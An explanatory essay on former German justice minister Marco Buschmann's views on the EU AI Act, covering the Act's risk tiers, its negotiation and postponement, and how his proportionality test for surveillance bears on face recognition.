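# Marco Buschmann on AI regulation: innovation and fundamental rights

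## Who is Marco Buschmann, and what part did he play in the EU AI Act?

Marco Buschmann, Germany's Federal Minister of Justice from 2021 to 2024, believed that rules on artificial intelligence should protect fundamental rights without holding back European innovation. On 2 February 2024, the day the member states' ambassadors approved the text of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, he said the Act had struck that balance. He added that Europe would have to keep watching the technology to maintain that balance.

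Buschmann is a lawyer from Gelsenkirchen. He worked in the Düsseldorf office of the law firm White & Case before entering the Bundestag, the federal parliament, in 2009. There he specialised in constitutional and economic law. His party, the Free Democratic Party (FDP), lost all its seats in 2013. He ran the party's organisation as federal executive director from 2014, returned to parliament in 2017 and served as the FDP group's chief whip until 2021. On 8 December 2021 he became justice minister under Chancellor Olaf Scholz, in the "traffic-light" coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and FDP. He left office on 7 November 2024, as the coalition broke up.

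The FDP is a small liberal party that claims to stand for both economic freedom, meaning few burdens on business, and civil liberties, meaning firm limits on what the state may do to its citizens. On many questions, both commitments favor a smaller role for the state. AI regulation is harder for the party because a rule that protects job applicants from opaque algorithms also places a burden on software firms.

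### Why a justice minister dealt with AI

No single ministry in the Scholz government was in charge of AI. Buschmann's justice ministry and the economics ministry of Robert Habeck, the Green vice-chancellor, jointly led Germany's side in the negotiations on the AI Act (Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Climate Action, 2024). A third minister, Volker Wissing, who like Buschmann belonged to the FDP, was responsible for digital policy in general. In a German Press Agency interview, published by Aussiedlerbote as *Wissing*, he said he thought parts of the finished law went too far.

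The pairing of economics and justice fits the purposes of the law. Article 1, in the German text published by the Council of the EU, commits the AI Act to improving the internal market, supporting innovation, and ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. An economics ministry would naturally look after the market and innovation, and a justice ministry after protection and rights, although Buschmann, as a liberal, cared about both.

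Officials and ministers from either ministry spoke for the whole government. In March 2022, three months into Buschmann's term, Christian Meyer-Seitz, a department head in the justice ministry, explained the German position to the Bundestag's digital committee. He confirmed that Germany would not use remote biometric identification, which recognizes people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. The planned EU law would allow it for some purposes, such as searching for missing children, but according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2022), any such use would still need a basis in national law.

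A year and a half later, the economics ministry sent parliament the government's fullest account of its negotiating position, in reply to questions from the Left Party. The Deutscher Bundestag published the reply as *Die Positionen der Bundesregierung in der weiteren Verhandlung zur KI-Verordnung* (2023). Much of the position was undecided. The government said it was still coordinating its view on whether the EU should ban systems that claim to read people's emotions, and on whether companies should have to disclose the copyrighted works on which they train generative AI. Any position that emerged was therefore a compromise among ministries run by three parties, so it is weak evidence of what Buschmann himself wanted.

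### What the AI Act requires: four uses

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, follows a risk-based approach, in which obligations grow with the risk of a use. *Risk levels*, published by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's regulator for networks and telecommunications, defines risk as the probability that harm will occur combined with the severity of that harm. Four uses show how the risk tiers work.

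A company's spam filter falls into the AI Act's lowest risk category. If it fails, someone misses an email. The Act adds no duties for systems of this kind, which the European Commission says make up the vast majority of AI systems now used in the EU.

People who use a customer chatbot, such as one that answers questions about a late parcel, must be able to know that they are dealing with a machine, so that they can decide how far to rely on it. Related duties cover AI-generated content, including a visible label on deepfakes. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a law firm's note to its clients, records that these transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026.

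**Software that ranks job applicants** is a high-risk AI system. The Commission's reason for regulating such uses is that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a particular result. A rejected applicant may then have no way to tell whether the software treated her unfairly. Before the developer may sell the product, it must:

- assess the risks and reduce them;
- use training data good enough to keep discriminatory results to a minimum;
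- make the system log its activity, so that someone can trace a result afterwards;
- write documentation from which the authorities can judge whether the system complies;
- give clear information to the employer that will use it;
- provide for human oversight, and for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The employer has duties too. The AI Act calls the developer of an AI system the provider and the user the deployer. In the example given in the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, the provider is the developer of a CV-screening tool and the deployer is a bank that uses it. The bank must ensure that people oversee the system and monitor how it works.

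The law exempts some personnel software that has no material influence on a decision, but the exemption is narrow. In a worked example on the European Commission's AI Act service desk, an airline's system determines whether candidates are eligible to fly long-haul or short-haul routes. The Commission treats that system as high-risk because its results feed directly into the decision. A program that scores applicants' answers and ranks the applicants is hard to distinguish from the airline's system.

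**Social scoring by a state** is in the Act's highest risk category, and documentation cannot make it lawful. The German government explained in its 2023 reply to parliament that an authority should not use data from one part of a person's life to treat them unfairly or disproportionately in an unrelated context. A welfare office that cut someone's benefits because of their behaviour on social media would be a clear example. The ban has applied since February 2025.

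The ban does not cover every score. A bank may still rate a borrower on relevant financial data, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, and such a system normally counts as high-risk. The bank is no longer exempt from the ban if it uses unrelated information about the customer's social life, or if the score leads to unjustified treatment. The ban can therefore apply to private companies as well as states.

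| Use | Tier | Main consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Minimal risk | No duties under the AI Act | – |
| Customer chatbot | Transparency risk | People must know it is a machine | 2 August 2026 |
| Ranking of job applicants | High risk | Strict requirements before sale and during use | 2 December 2027 |
| Social scoring | Unacceptable risk | Prohibited | 2 February 2025 |

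A system's tier depends on its use, regardless of the technology inside. The same language model could run the parcel chatbot and, with different instructions, grade job applications. This made it unclear which tier the model itself belonged in, a problem that became pressing once ChatGPT and similar products had spread.

The German government answered in August 2023 that foundation models should not count as high-risk in themselves, because they have no specific purpose from which to judge the risk. The final law regulates them separately, as general-purpose AI models. Their providers have duties on transparency and copyright. Providers of the most capable or widely used models, which could pose "systemic risks" in the law's terms, must also assess and mitigate those risks. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025. A year later the AI Office, a body within the Commission, gained the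 power to enforce them. It can demand technical documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines.

### How the law came about

Most of the negotiations fell within Buschmann's term. The main dates, most of them from the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act*, are these:

- **April 2021.** The European Commission proposed the regulation. The FDP was then in opposition in Berlin.
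- **6 December 2022.** The Council, in which the governments of the member states sit, adopted its position unanimously.
- **June 2023.** The European Parliament adopted its own position, and the trilogue began: the talks in which Parliament, Council and Commission settle the final text of an EU law.
- **9 December 2023.** Negotiators reached a provisional agreement after three days of talks.
- **2 February 2024.** The member states unanimously approved the agreed text in Coreper, the committee of their ambassadors to the EU.
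- **21 May 2024.** The Council formally adopted the law.
- **1 August 2024.** The AI Act entered into force.

Germany voted for the Council's position in December 2022 with a reservation. In the three-sentence *Statement by Germany* (Council of the EU, 2022), it supported the text but saw "some need for improvements on certain aspects" and trusted that the coming negotiations would take these seriously. The statement refers to written comments of 8 November 2022 for details. The later reply to parliament identifies one of these aspects. Germany did not want EU law to rule out retrospective biometric identification, for instance when investigators evaluate recordings as evidence. The government insisted that any such use in Germany would still need a legal basis that satisfied the constitution.

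Germany thus voted in favour, and its statement listed changes it wanted without committing anyone else to them. The statement also showed where Germany would push in the trilogue. The government told parliament that it was still negotiating on the basis of the Council's position and the improvements it had asked for, and that it would otherwise decide at short notice as compromises came up. By February 2024 it had settled at least one of the questions it had left open the summer before. Habeck's ministry now listed the ban on emotion recognition in the workplace among the milestones of the negotiations.

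The AI Act's obligations apply in stages after its entry into force. The first prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025, almost three months after Buschmann had left the ministry, so he never administered any of the obligations in the law he had helped to negotiate. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Those for uses such as hiring moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys, which already had a later deadline, moved to 2 August 2028. When Buschmann said in February 2024 that the AI Act had found the right balance, he could judge only its text, because none of its rules applied yet.

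### The sources for his views

Buschmann's only known statement about AI regulation is an eight-sentence comment of 2 February 2024, printed below one by Habeck in a government press release. He may well have said more, since a minister gives many speeches and interviews in three years. But no detailed, article-by-article position of his on AI is known, though one might expect one from a minister whose officials negotiated the law.

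His other statements bear on the subject indirectly. Judging by its title, the most promising is *Law and Freedom in the Digital Age* (2023), a keynote he gave in Berlin in September 2023 to a forum on EU-US legal and economic relations. Its declared theme was the balance between civil liberties and law enforcement. He approached this as a classical liberal, starting from the freedom of the individual and asking the state to justify each restriction.

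The FDP also republished at least eight press interviews he gave between November 2022 and August 2024, none of which has AI in its headline. The closest are the FDP's *BUSCHMANN-Interview* of January 2023, whose headline describes digitalisation as a process of change and not a matter of procurement, and an April 2023 interview by Vates and Decker (2023), in *BUSCHMANN-Interview*, on the rights of victims of digital violence. Emmrich and Unger (2024), in *BUSCHMANN-Interview*, questioned him for a newspaper group three days after the Coreper vote, but even then the headline was about his plans in family law.

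Buschmann was blunter on social media, mostly about surveillance. When Interior Minister Nancy Faeser wanted to let the federal police secretly enter homes to install spying software, he announced there that this would not be allowed, according to heise online's *Breaking a taboo*.

Official documents such as the statement of December 2022 and the reply of August 2023 contain far more detail on AI than anything Buschmann published under his own name. They show what he was prepared to support as a member of the cabinet, though not what he would have written alone. Wissing's remarks show how another liberal in the same government saw the law, and he was noticeably less content with it than Buschmann.

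## How did he want AI rules to balance innovation and risk?

Buschmann thought the AI Act both promoted innovation and dealt appropriately with risk, but he is not known to have said how he would have settled a conflict between the two.

### The statement of 2 February 2024

In his comment, published by the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Climate Action, Buschmann first called the day of the vote "a good day for innovation and for the fundamental rights in Europe", presenting the two as compatible. He did not mention fundamental rights again, and instead weighed innovation against "risks". Risks are a matter of degree and can be outweighed by a large enough benefit, whereas anyone who wants to restrict a fundamental right has to justify doing so. The AI Act deals with both safety risks, such as a faulty lift control, and discrimination, such as a hiring program that marks down women.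 Buschmann's formula covers both without distinguishing them.

He then said that the Act "strikes the right balance between innovation and protection from risks". He gave no measure of this balance, such as an estimate of compliance costs or an example of a rule that negotiators had rightly softened, beyond saying that the new framework addresses risks "in an appropriate way". To a German constitutional lawyer, that phrase would suggest the principle of proportionality, which requires a restriction of liberty to be suitable, necessary and appropriate for its purpose. On that reading, he meant that the Act burdens companies no more than the risks justify. Habeck also said that the balancing act had succeeded, so this was the government's position as much as Buschmann's own opinion.

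His claim that Europe had become a pioneer is true of legislation, because no other jurisdiction had a comprehensive AI law. This does not mean that Europe leads in building AI or that regulating first helps European firms. They gain a head start if other countries copy the rules, but otherwise they bear costs that many of their competitors avoid at home.

Buschmann ended by saying that Europe had to monitor and evaluate developments in AI, and that this was "the only way" to keep ensuring the right balance. He thereby conceded that the balance was right, at most, for AI as it stood in February 2024, when most of the Act's duties were still more than two years away. He did not say who should evaluate the developments, what findings should lead to a change, or whether he expected the rules to become lighter or stricter. Looking ahead, Habeck promised lean structures and little red tape in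 applying the Act, but did not raise the possibility that the text itself might need revision.

### What Germany counted as gains

The two ministries listed several results of the negotiations as milestones. Four of them concern innovation.

The Act regulates products and exempts research and development. A university group can build a program that ranks job applicants and test it in the lab without preparing the documentation a seller would need. In its August 2023 reply, published by the Deutscher Bundestag, the government welcomed this exemption in principle but added that researchers should still follow their own professional standards. It is harder to define where research ends. The Left Party pointed out that ChatGPT was labeled a research prototype although OpenAI had put it on the market. The government answered that only further negotiation could settle whether the exemption should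 end once a system moves into commercial use.

A product law also leaves a gap in the protection of rights. It deals with the company that makes a system and the organisation that uses it, but not with the people the system affects, such as a rejected job applicant. The government told parliament that it was departing from classic product regulation on this point and pressing for rights for those people.

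Developers of general-purpose models have only limited duties, and the ministries claimed some of the credit for that. The duties rise in steps with the computing power used to train a model, as Plattform Lernende Systeme's *AI Act der Europäischen Union* (2024) explains, so developers of smaller models generally avoid the strictest ones.

Copyright is one example of such a limit. In August 2023 the government had no agreed view on whether developers should disclose the protected works they train on. By 1 December it had one, and this time Buschmann's ministry sent the answer to parliament, published as the Bundesregierung's *Auswirkungen von Künstlicher Intelligenz auf das Urheberrecht im Kulturbereich* (2023). Germany wanted reasonable and technically feasible transparency, so that authors could find out whether a developer had used their works or ignored their objections. Philipp Hacker,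 a law professor at the European University Viadrina, described the eventual rule at a press briefing the following month, transcribed in Science Media Center Germany's *Endspurt beim AI Act* (2024). He said a developer with 20 billion data points need not check each one for protected material, because a summary of the datasets with some explanation is enough. This spares developers an almost impossible task, but a novelist may not be able to learn from the summary whether her book is in the data.

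The Decoder reported that the ministry also saw no need for stricter measures on chatbots in general, because publishers could already take action against illegal use of their works.

Codes of practice serve as a stopgap until European standards exist, because standards turn the general wording of a law into technical specifications and take years to write. Providers of general-purpose models and other interested parties help to draw up the codes. The ministries justified this approach by the speed of AI development, and a code is easier to rewrite than a regulation. Hacker saw another advantage in the companies' industry knowledge. The Commission examines the codes and can declare them generally valid, which limits the danger that companies write rules to suit themselves.

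The German government proposed the rules on **regulatory sandboxes**, in which a firm tests a new system under the regulator's supervision before selling it. The legal scholar Buchheim argued in a podcast by ZEVEDI, a German centre for research on digitalisation, that anything a firm learns in a sandbox gives it an advantage over competitors that didn't take part. He thought the public benefits too, because people can object to a system only if they know that someone is testing it.

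This benefit has been slow to arrive. In May 2024 the German AI Association (KI Bundesverband) listed the design of the sandboxes among the open questions in *Annahme des AI Acts durch den Rat der Europäischen Union* (2024). Almost two years later, the next government's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, was still presenting the draft law under which the Bundesnetzagentur would run a sandbox, in a Bundestag speech, *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, Dr. Karsten Wildberger* (2026).

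The Left Party also asked whether generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, video or sound, should in principle count as high-risk because it can mass-produce misleading content. In its August 2023 reply, the government rejected a blanket classification, as it did for foundation models, and preferred to keep the high-risk rules for particular fields of use. A blanket rule would have imposed the same requirements on a program that drafts birthday greetings as on one that ranks job applicants.

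The government was still considering special requirements for generative AI. It said these had to be proportionate and workable along the chain of firms from model developer to final user, and must not lead companies to delay developing generative AI in Europe. A letter from Habeck's ministry gave this as the position of the whole government. That position fits what Buschmann said five months later, but he may have had little to do with the wording.

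### His own warnings, and AI in the courts

Buschmann often warned against over-regulation, but none of his known warnings is about AI. In Anger and Sigmund's *BUSCHMANN-Interview* (2023), published in the business daily *Handelsblatt* on 21 July, he compared companies to Gulliver, held down by many small threads. He said the government had to cut the threads and then make sure few new ones appeared.

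Five weeks later, in Jungholt and Schuster's *BUSCHMANN-Interview* (2023) for *Welt am Sonntag*, he said German firms were suffering from "bureaucracy burn-out". He suggested reviewing regulations regularly. The state could suspend a rule for a while and repeal it if no serious disruption followed. He added that many regulations came from Europe, and that he and Habeck wanted to talk to the Commission about removing old burdens and avoiding new ones. Their ministries were then leading Germany's side in the talks on a large new European law, which neither he nor his interviewers mentioned.

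These complaints make it likely that he cared about the paperwork the AI Act would cause, but they are not clear criticism of the Act itself. Five months later he called it balanced, and he gave no public sign of thinking it too burdensome.

He did speak about the state's use of AI. In Sehl and Zimmermann's *BUSCHMANN-Interview*, published by Legal Tribune Online on 14 July 2023, the interviewers asked about what they called a kind of ChatGPT for the judiciary, which he had set in motion. They said people who worked in the courts had more basic worries, because prosecutors' file formats were incompatible and staff printed out documents only to scan them again.

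Buschmann said that some might consider language AI too utopian to attempt, and that this habit of putting things off had left the German state digitally backward. He said people who can sign up for a streaming service in minutes expect courts to be quick too, and the state would lose their respect if it were slow. Alongside language AI, the federal government and the states were examining common IT standards to end the printing and scanning of documents.

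In this interview he treated hesitation as the main danger and did not discuss what could go wrong when a court relies on a language model. The AI Act addresses that risk by classifying software that helps judges research or interpret facts and law as high-risk, though it excludes tools for side tasks such as anonymising judgments. Some of the court projects he was defending could therefore fall under the strict requirements he was helping to negotiate.

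### Did the Act strike the right balance?

Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, criticized the December 2023 agreement. Within hours, its managing director, Bernhard Rohleder, called it a success for the shop window at the expense of business and society (Bitkom, 2023). He objected mainly to the rules for general-purpose models, arguing that the EU had promised to regulate uses according to their risk but was now regulating a technology regardless of its use. He welcomed the codes of practice but complained that they would cover only a small part of the requirements, with the rest fixed rigidly in the law.

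On the day of Buschmann's statement, Bitkom's Susanne Dehmel said the Act would hardly create more legal certainty. She said in Bitkom's *Umsetzung des AI Acts entscheidet über Europas Chancen bei KI* (2024) that some of its requirements duplicated or contradicted existing rules on medical devices and machinery. The association also feared that small firms would face 27 national interpretations of the Act.

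Bitkom represents companies that have to pay for compliance, so its alarm is unsurprising. It was partly right about general-purpose models, because duties on a model apply regardless of its use, which departs from the original design. But these duties increase with the model's power, so they still reflect risk.

Hacker was more favorable at the press briefing in January 2024, saying Europe was better off with this text than without it. He welcomed the likely failure of the late resistance from Germany, France and Italy. He called the rules for foundation models narrow and relatively proportionate, and thought even minimum safeguards on biometric identification were better than none.

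His criticisms nevertheless overlapped with Bitkom's. He thought the Act fitted badly with existing law on medical devices, lending and insurance, and expected the duplication to produce bureaucracy that harms innovation. Large companies could absorb the compliance costs, but small and medium-sized ones would struggle, especially with high-risk systems. Hacker would rather have called these systems "high impact", because the category includes medicine and education, where skilled workers are scarce and AI could do a lot of good.

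Björn Ommer, an AI researcher at LMU Munich who spoke at the same briefing, worried that the many grey areas in the text would favour large firms, which can bear the legal risk.

Bitkom and Hacker disagreed partly because Bitkom compared the Act with the lighter, use-based law that the industry had hoped for, while Hacker compared it with having no law. Hacker's reasons support the decision to approve the Act, but they do not establish Buschmann's stronger claim that it struck the right balance. A law can be better than none and still favor innovation or protection too heavily, or protect people badly at a high cost.

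### The Digital Omnibus

By autumn 2025 companies had some experience of preparing for the Act. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), a study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, is based on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies, associations and civil society groups. The sample was small and deliberately varied, and the German AI Association helped with contacts, so the study is good evidence of what kinds of problem arise but not of how common they are.

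Most interviewees supported the Act's aims, and companies generally liked the risk-based approach. SAP preferred one European law to 27 national ones. The difficulty was in applying the Act. The online bank N26 estimated that its conformity assessment overlapped by about 90% with risk-management rules that German banks already follow. Tiplu, a medical software firm, did not know how an auditor would check its products, because Germany had not yet designated the authorities. One unnamed AI company said that lawmakers had tried to please everyone and "ended up being suboptimal for everyone", nearly the opposite of Buschmann's verdict.

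Interviewees also disagreed about the pioneering role he had praised. A civil society representative valued the Act as a model for other countries. Another interviewee thought it would be a good law if it applied worldwide, but a disaster for Europe's economy if it applied only in Europe.

Hacker and colleagues concluded that the EU should simplify the Act by removing overlaps and clarifying duties, without weakening its safeguards. They listed changes to the deadlines among the short-term reforms. Civil society groups were wary of this. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil rights organisation, found it somewhat hypocritical of businesses to help cause delays and then cite them as a reason to reopen the law.

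The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and negotiators agreed on its AI provisions on 7 May 2026. The German government had hoped for more improvements but intended to approve the deal, according to Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026). A year earlier, Wildberger had asked for more time for companies, and Table.Media reported that he considered parts of the Act outdated.

The amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It also made the Act stricter in one respect by banning AI apps that produce fake nude images of people (The National Law Review, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026).

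The delay is little evidence that Buschmann misjudged the balance if he meant only that the requirements were proportionate to the risks. The high-risk duties had not yet applied to anyone, so nobody could measure their costs or benefits in practice. If he also meant that firms could comply on the timetable in the text, he was too optimistic, because key standards were late and several member states had no working supervisory authority. Some of the difficulty was foreseeable in February 2024, when Bitkom and Hacker were already warning about overlap and the burden on small firms.

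The Omnibus is only partly the review he asked for. He wanted Europe to watch developments in AI and adjust, and the ban on nudification apps is such an adjustment. The postponement was mostly a response to the slow preparation of the Act itself. It also differed from the trial suspension he proposed in 2023, which tests a working rule by switching it off. Lawmakers cannot learn much about a rule's effects by delaying it before it has applied. Because he never said what the review should look for, almost any amendment could pass as the one he had in mind. His opinion of the Omnibus is not known.

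Pressure for change continued in both directions after the amendment took effect. In August 2026, Siemens head Roland Busch again warned against slowing AI through regulation, according to trend's *Siemens-Chef warnt vor zu viel Regulierung bei KI* (2026). In September, members of several parliamentary groups called for more safety and independence in AI, according to the dpa-AFX report *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026).

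Busch's complaint is relevant to Buschmann's idea of keeping the balance through regular review. Busch said that passing a law like the AI Act takes perhaps two years, during which AI models may advance six or eight times. The Act took three years from proposal to adoption. The Omnibus needed only eight months, but it mainly changed dates that everyone knew were coming.

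## Which civil liberties did he defend, and how do they bear on AI?

Buschmann mainly defended people's freedom to speak, write and move without the state watching them. He gave his reasons most fully in his September 2023 keynote, "Law and Freedom in the Digital Age". The speech does not discuss AI regulation, but its test for surveillance powers is easy to apply to face recognition, one of the most disputed subjects in the AI Act negotiations.

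### The argument of the keynote

Buschmann started from the principle that the state must justify each restriction of liberty. The magazine *Focus* quoted this credo back to him in Tuma and Wernig's *BUSCHMANN-Interview* (2022). He called "in dubio pro libertate" ("when in doubt, for liberty") the life principle of all liberals.

In the keynote, Buschmann said the threshold for intervention by regulators or criminal courts should be high, online as well as offline. He was talking about disputes between people on social networks, not objecting to all regulation of technology companies, and he accepted quite a few duties for platforms. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, they may not delete posts arbitrarily, must review a deletion on request, and must state in their terms which content they restrict and which algorithms they use. They must also give users an easy way to report unlawful content.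 His example of bad practice was TikTok, which he said apparently used word filters to suppress certain topics without telling anyone. This is the closest the speech comes to AI, and his remedy was transparency, which the AI Act also relies on.

He wanted the proportionality test applied rigorously to restrictions by the state itself. Under this test, a measure must be suitable, meaning it helps to achieve its purpose; necessary, meaning no milder measure would work equally well; and appropriate, meaning its harm is not out of proportion to its benefit. A measure that fails any of these requirements is unlawful.

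Buschmann counted the "chilling effect" among the harms of surveillance. People who feel watched may change what they say, even if nobody ever looks at their data. He admitted that the sense of being watched may be only a vague feeling, but said behavioural research had shown that such feelings influence behaviour. This matters for AI because software can monitor far more people than police officers can.

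### Why he preferred the quick freeze

His own example was telecommunications data, such as who called whom and which IP address a customer used. Blanket retention requires providers to store such data on all their customers in case the police need it later. With a "quick freeze", a provider secures data only when there is concrete suspicion of a serious crime. A judge must approve the freeze, and the police need a second judicial decision before they can examine the data.

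He argued that retention had failed even as a crime-fighting tool, because it had no measurable effect on solving crimes during the few years Germany used it. If he was right, retention was not even suitable. But a freeze, though milder, is not always as effective as retention, because it can save only what the provider has not yet deleted. The necessity test therefore does not clearly settle the choice between them.

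Retention and a freeze differ more clearly on the appropriateness test. Retention affects everyone with a phone, nearly all of them innocent, and can make them feel constantly watched, while a freeze affects people connected with a particular suspicion. Buschmann thought the burden of retention was too great even if it would help some investigations.

He said the European Court of Justice shared his view, and he included IP addresses in his objection. In its 2022 SpaceNet judgment on the German rules, the Court rejected general retention of traffic and location data but allowed states to have IP addresses stored for a limited period to fight serious crime. His objection to storing IP addresses was therefore a political choice that went beyond what the Court required.

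He circulated a quick-freeze draft among the ministries in autumn 2024, shortly before he left office, according to the FDP's *Wir lassen weitere Schritte folgen* (2024).

He used the same reasoning for his planned law against digital violence. He rejected a duty to use real names online and blanket storage of data to identify abusive users. Under his plan, a court could order a provider to keep the data about one statement, and would reveal the author only if it found the statement unlawful.

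### Private messages

Buschmann most strongly opposed "chat monitoring", a European Commission proposal that could require services to scan private messages. He compared it to the state steaming open every private letter to check for illegal content. He said it was incompatible with data protection and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and had no place in a state governed by the rule of law.

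Software would have to do the scanning, because no authority could read so many messages. Buschmann thought checking everyone's letters was no less intrusive when software did it.

His account was one-sided, however, because he did not mention in this passage that the proposal was meant to combat child sexual abuse. A proportionality test has to weigh that purpose, which is among the most important a law can have. He could still have concluded that scanning everyone's messages was disproportionate, but his comparison with letters leaves out this step.

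### An illustration: face recognition in a station

Buschmann did not discuss the following case. It shows how his test might work for an AI system.

Suppose someone has kidnapped a girl, and the police think the kidnapper will take her through a large railway station. Cameras there measure every passing face and compare it with photographs of the two. The system deletes the measurements of everyone who does not match.

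The system is suitable if it has a fair chance of spotting them, and false alarms reduce that chance. If 100,000 people pass the cameras in a day and the software wrongly flags one in a thousand, officers would have to deal with about 100 false alarms. These may affect some groups more than others. According to heise online's *Data protection amendment*, Simone Ruf of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte told a Bundestag hearing that automated face recognition often misidentifies people who are not white.

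Whether the search is necessary depends on the alternatives. Officers with photographs at the platform gates might work as well in a small station but probably not in a large one. The police would also have to limit the search to stations and hours where the pair could plausibly appear.

Appropriateness is the hardest part. The search has a concrete trigger and could require a judge's approval, as a quick freeze does. But it measures the faces of thousands of people whom nobody suspects, just as data retention stores records of their calls. The benefit could well justify that for a few hours when a child's life is at stake. A permanent system that looks for anyone on a long list of wanted people would be much harder to defend. Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, pointed out at the same hearing that people who feel monitored may stay away from a demonstration,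 which is an example of the chilling effect Buschmann describes.

So his test would probably rule out permanent face recognition in stations, but not every emergency use.

### What Germany wanted from the AI Act

The 2021 coalition agreement was stricter than this. It rejected biometric surveillance and called for EU law to rule out biometric recognition in public spaces.

The AI Act did not go that far. The European Parliament initially wanted a general ban on biometric mass surveillance, but the member states opposed it. The Act prohibits the police from using live identification in public spaces, with exceptions that, according to heise online, include targeted searches for victims of kidnapping, human trafficking and sexual exploitation, and the prevention of a specific and present terrorist threat. Any such use must be limited in time and place and authorised by a court or an independent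 authority, normally in advance. The kidnapping case above could meet these conditions.

The Act permits retrospective identification from recordings as a high-risk use. The Left Party had called Germany's support for this a departure from the coalition agreement. The government denied this in an August 2023 reply published by the Deutscher Bundestag, arguing that the agreement rejected only biometric recording "for surveillance purposes".

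That distinction is reasonable for a single recording of a robbery. But the reply did not address the agreement's other sentence, which calls for excluding biometric recognition in public spaces through EU law and makes no exception for recordings. Retrospective use can be as intrusive as live use. If the police keep a month of station footage, they can reconstruct where a person went each day. On Buschmann's test, the number of people affected and the reason for the search matter more than whether the software is used live or afterwards.

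Asked whether it supported letting member states decide on the use of live identification, the government referred only to the continuing negotiations. By the time of the hearing on data protection law, the coalition agreed that it did not want to use the Act's remaining loopholes for biometric surveillance, but it had not yet written a ban into the bill. Eike Richter, a constitutional lawyer at the Hamburg Police Academy, said such identification was already prohibited as long as no law permitted it, but that this safeguard was apparently ineffective. Marx cited a secret surveillance system developed for a police department in Saxony, which other states had begun to use. Richter said an explicit ban would be constitutional and might even be required.

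Svenja Hahn, the FDP's own negotiator in the European Parliament, objected that the final text of the AI Act left too much room for biometric surveillance. Buschmann, who praised the Act as balanced, is not known to have answered her. The coalition's position partly addresses her objection, since a country can decline to use surveillance that the Act permits, but this protects people only as long as the government of the day agrees.

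The government had also pressed for rights for people affected by AI systems. The final Act lets anyone complain to the supervisory authority about a breach. It also gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on certain high-risk systems for a decision that significantly affects them. It is unclear how much of this was Germany's doing.

The government saw no need to strengthen human review. In its reply, it pointed to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which in principle gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by machines. It said that where software only prepares a decision, a human makes the final one. This gives a job applicant little protection if the recruiter reads only the twenty applications that the software ranks highest. If hers is not among them, a human has formally made the decision without anyone reading her application.

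The government was firmer about the courts, which were Buschmann's field. It wanted high and binding standards, especially against discrimination, and ruled out leaving communication in the core of the administration of justice to generative language models.

### Searching the web by face

In August 2024, a draft from Nancy Faeser's interior ministry proposed a different use of face recognition. Police searching for suspected terrorists and serious criminals could compare biometric data with publicly accessible online material. According to heise online, the draft covered contact persons, victims and witnesses as well as suspects, and allowed recognition by movement or speech patterns.

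Buschmann publicly rejected the secret home searches in this draft. Aussiedlerbote's *Minister of Justice Buschmann rejects Faeser's BKA plans* quotes him telling the newspaper *Bild* that such a proposal would not pass the cabinet. He is not known to have commented specifically on the face search.

On 23 August an attacker killed three people at a festival in Solingen. Six days later Buschmann and Faeser presented a security package with a state secretary from the economics ministry. According to the German Interior Ministry's *Security package following terrorist attack in Solingen* (2024), the package included the face search, which Faeser explained. Buschmann called the whole package "highly effective, very substantial" in a government text republished by Publicnow.

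Like a quick freeze, a search for one suspect's face begins with a concrete suspicion, but to find that face quickly, somebody must first collect and index the faces of a great many other people. Erik Tuchtfeld of D64, a digital policy association close to the Social Democrats, said a related power for the migration office would work only with "huge, indiscriminate facial databases", according to heise online's *Facial recognition*. The Chaos Computer Club pointed out that the AI Act prohibits using AI to build such databases by mass collection of faces from the internet. The ministries promised in a joint paper, BMI, BMJ and BMWK (2024), that investigators' new powers would comply with the AI Act. If that means searching without such a database, it is not obvious how the search would work.

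The FDP's members of parliament narrowed the proposal. According to the FDP-Fraktion's *Infopapier zu den Änderungen im Sicherheitspaket* (2024), they excluded witnesses from the biometric comparison and secured an independent scientific evaluation. Before the police could first use the search, the whole government would also have to settle the technical questions, with the federal data protection commissioner involved. These were real safeguards, but the last one postponed the question of the database.

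The Bundestag passed the bill on 18 October 2024, and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, rejected it the same day. The FDP blamed the states led by the conservative CDU and CSU, who wanted wider powers. Buschmann wrote on X that anyone who preferred doing nothing on security to doing a little was acting irresponsibly.

He therefore supported a law that contained the face search, at least in its narrowed form. He had threatened to block the plan for secret home searches in cabinet, but is not known to have threatened to block the face search. Perhaps he thought that suspicion and safeguards made it proportionate. He may also have accepted it to secure a package he wanted for other reasons, particularly on migration.

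### The Federal Police law of 2026

The next government went further. On 25 September 2026 the Bundestag and the Bundesrat passed a reform that allows the Federal Police, responsible for security at railway stations and airports, to use live face recognition in particularly dangerous situations. Supporters said it could be used to search for a kidnapped child, according to the Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026).

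The Bundestag had already voted in July, but the law needed a majority of all Bundestag members, not just those present. The second vote was 322 to 134, with 118 abstentions. A federal law still needs the president's signature and publication before it can take effect, and no report of either was known by early December 2026.

Because the law is restricted to emergencies, it comes close to the version of the station example that could pass Buschmann's test. Biometric Update's *German lawmakers approve live facial recognition use by federal police* describes the condition as urgent danger to the state or an individual. Much depends on how strictly the police and courts interpret that condition. The Greens doubted the legal basis, and the Left warned that excessive surveillance could become normal.

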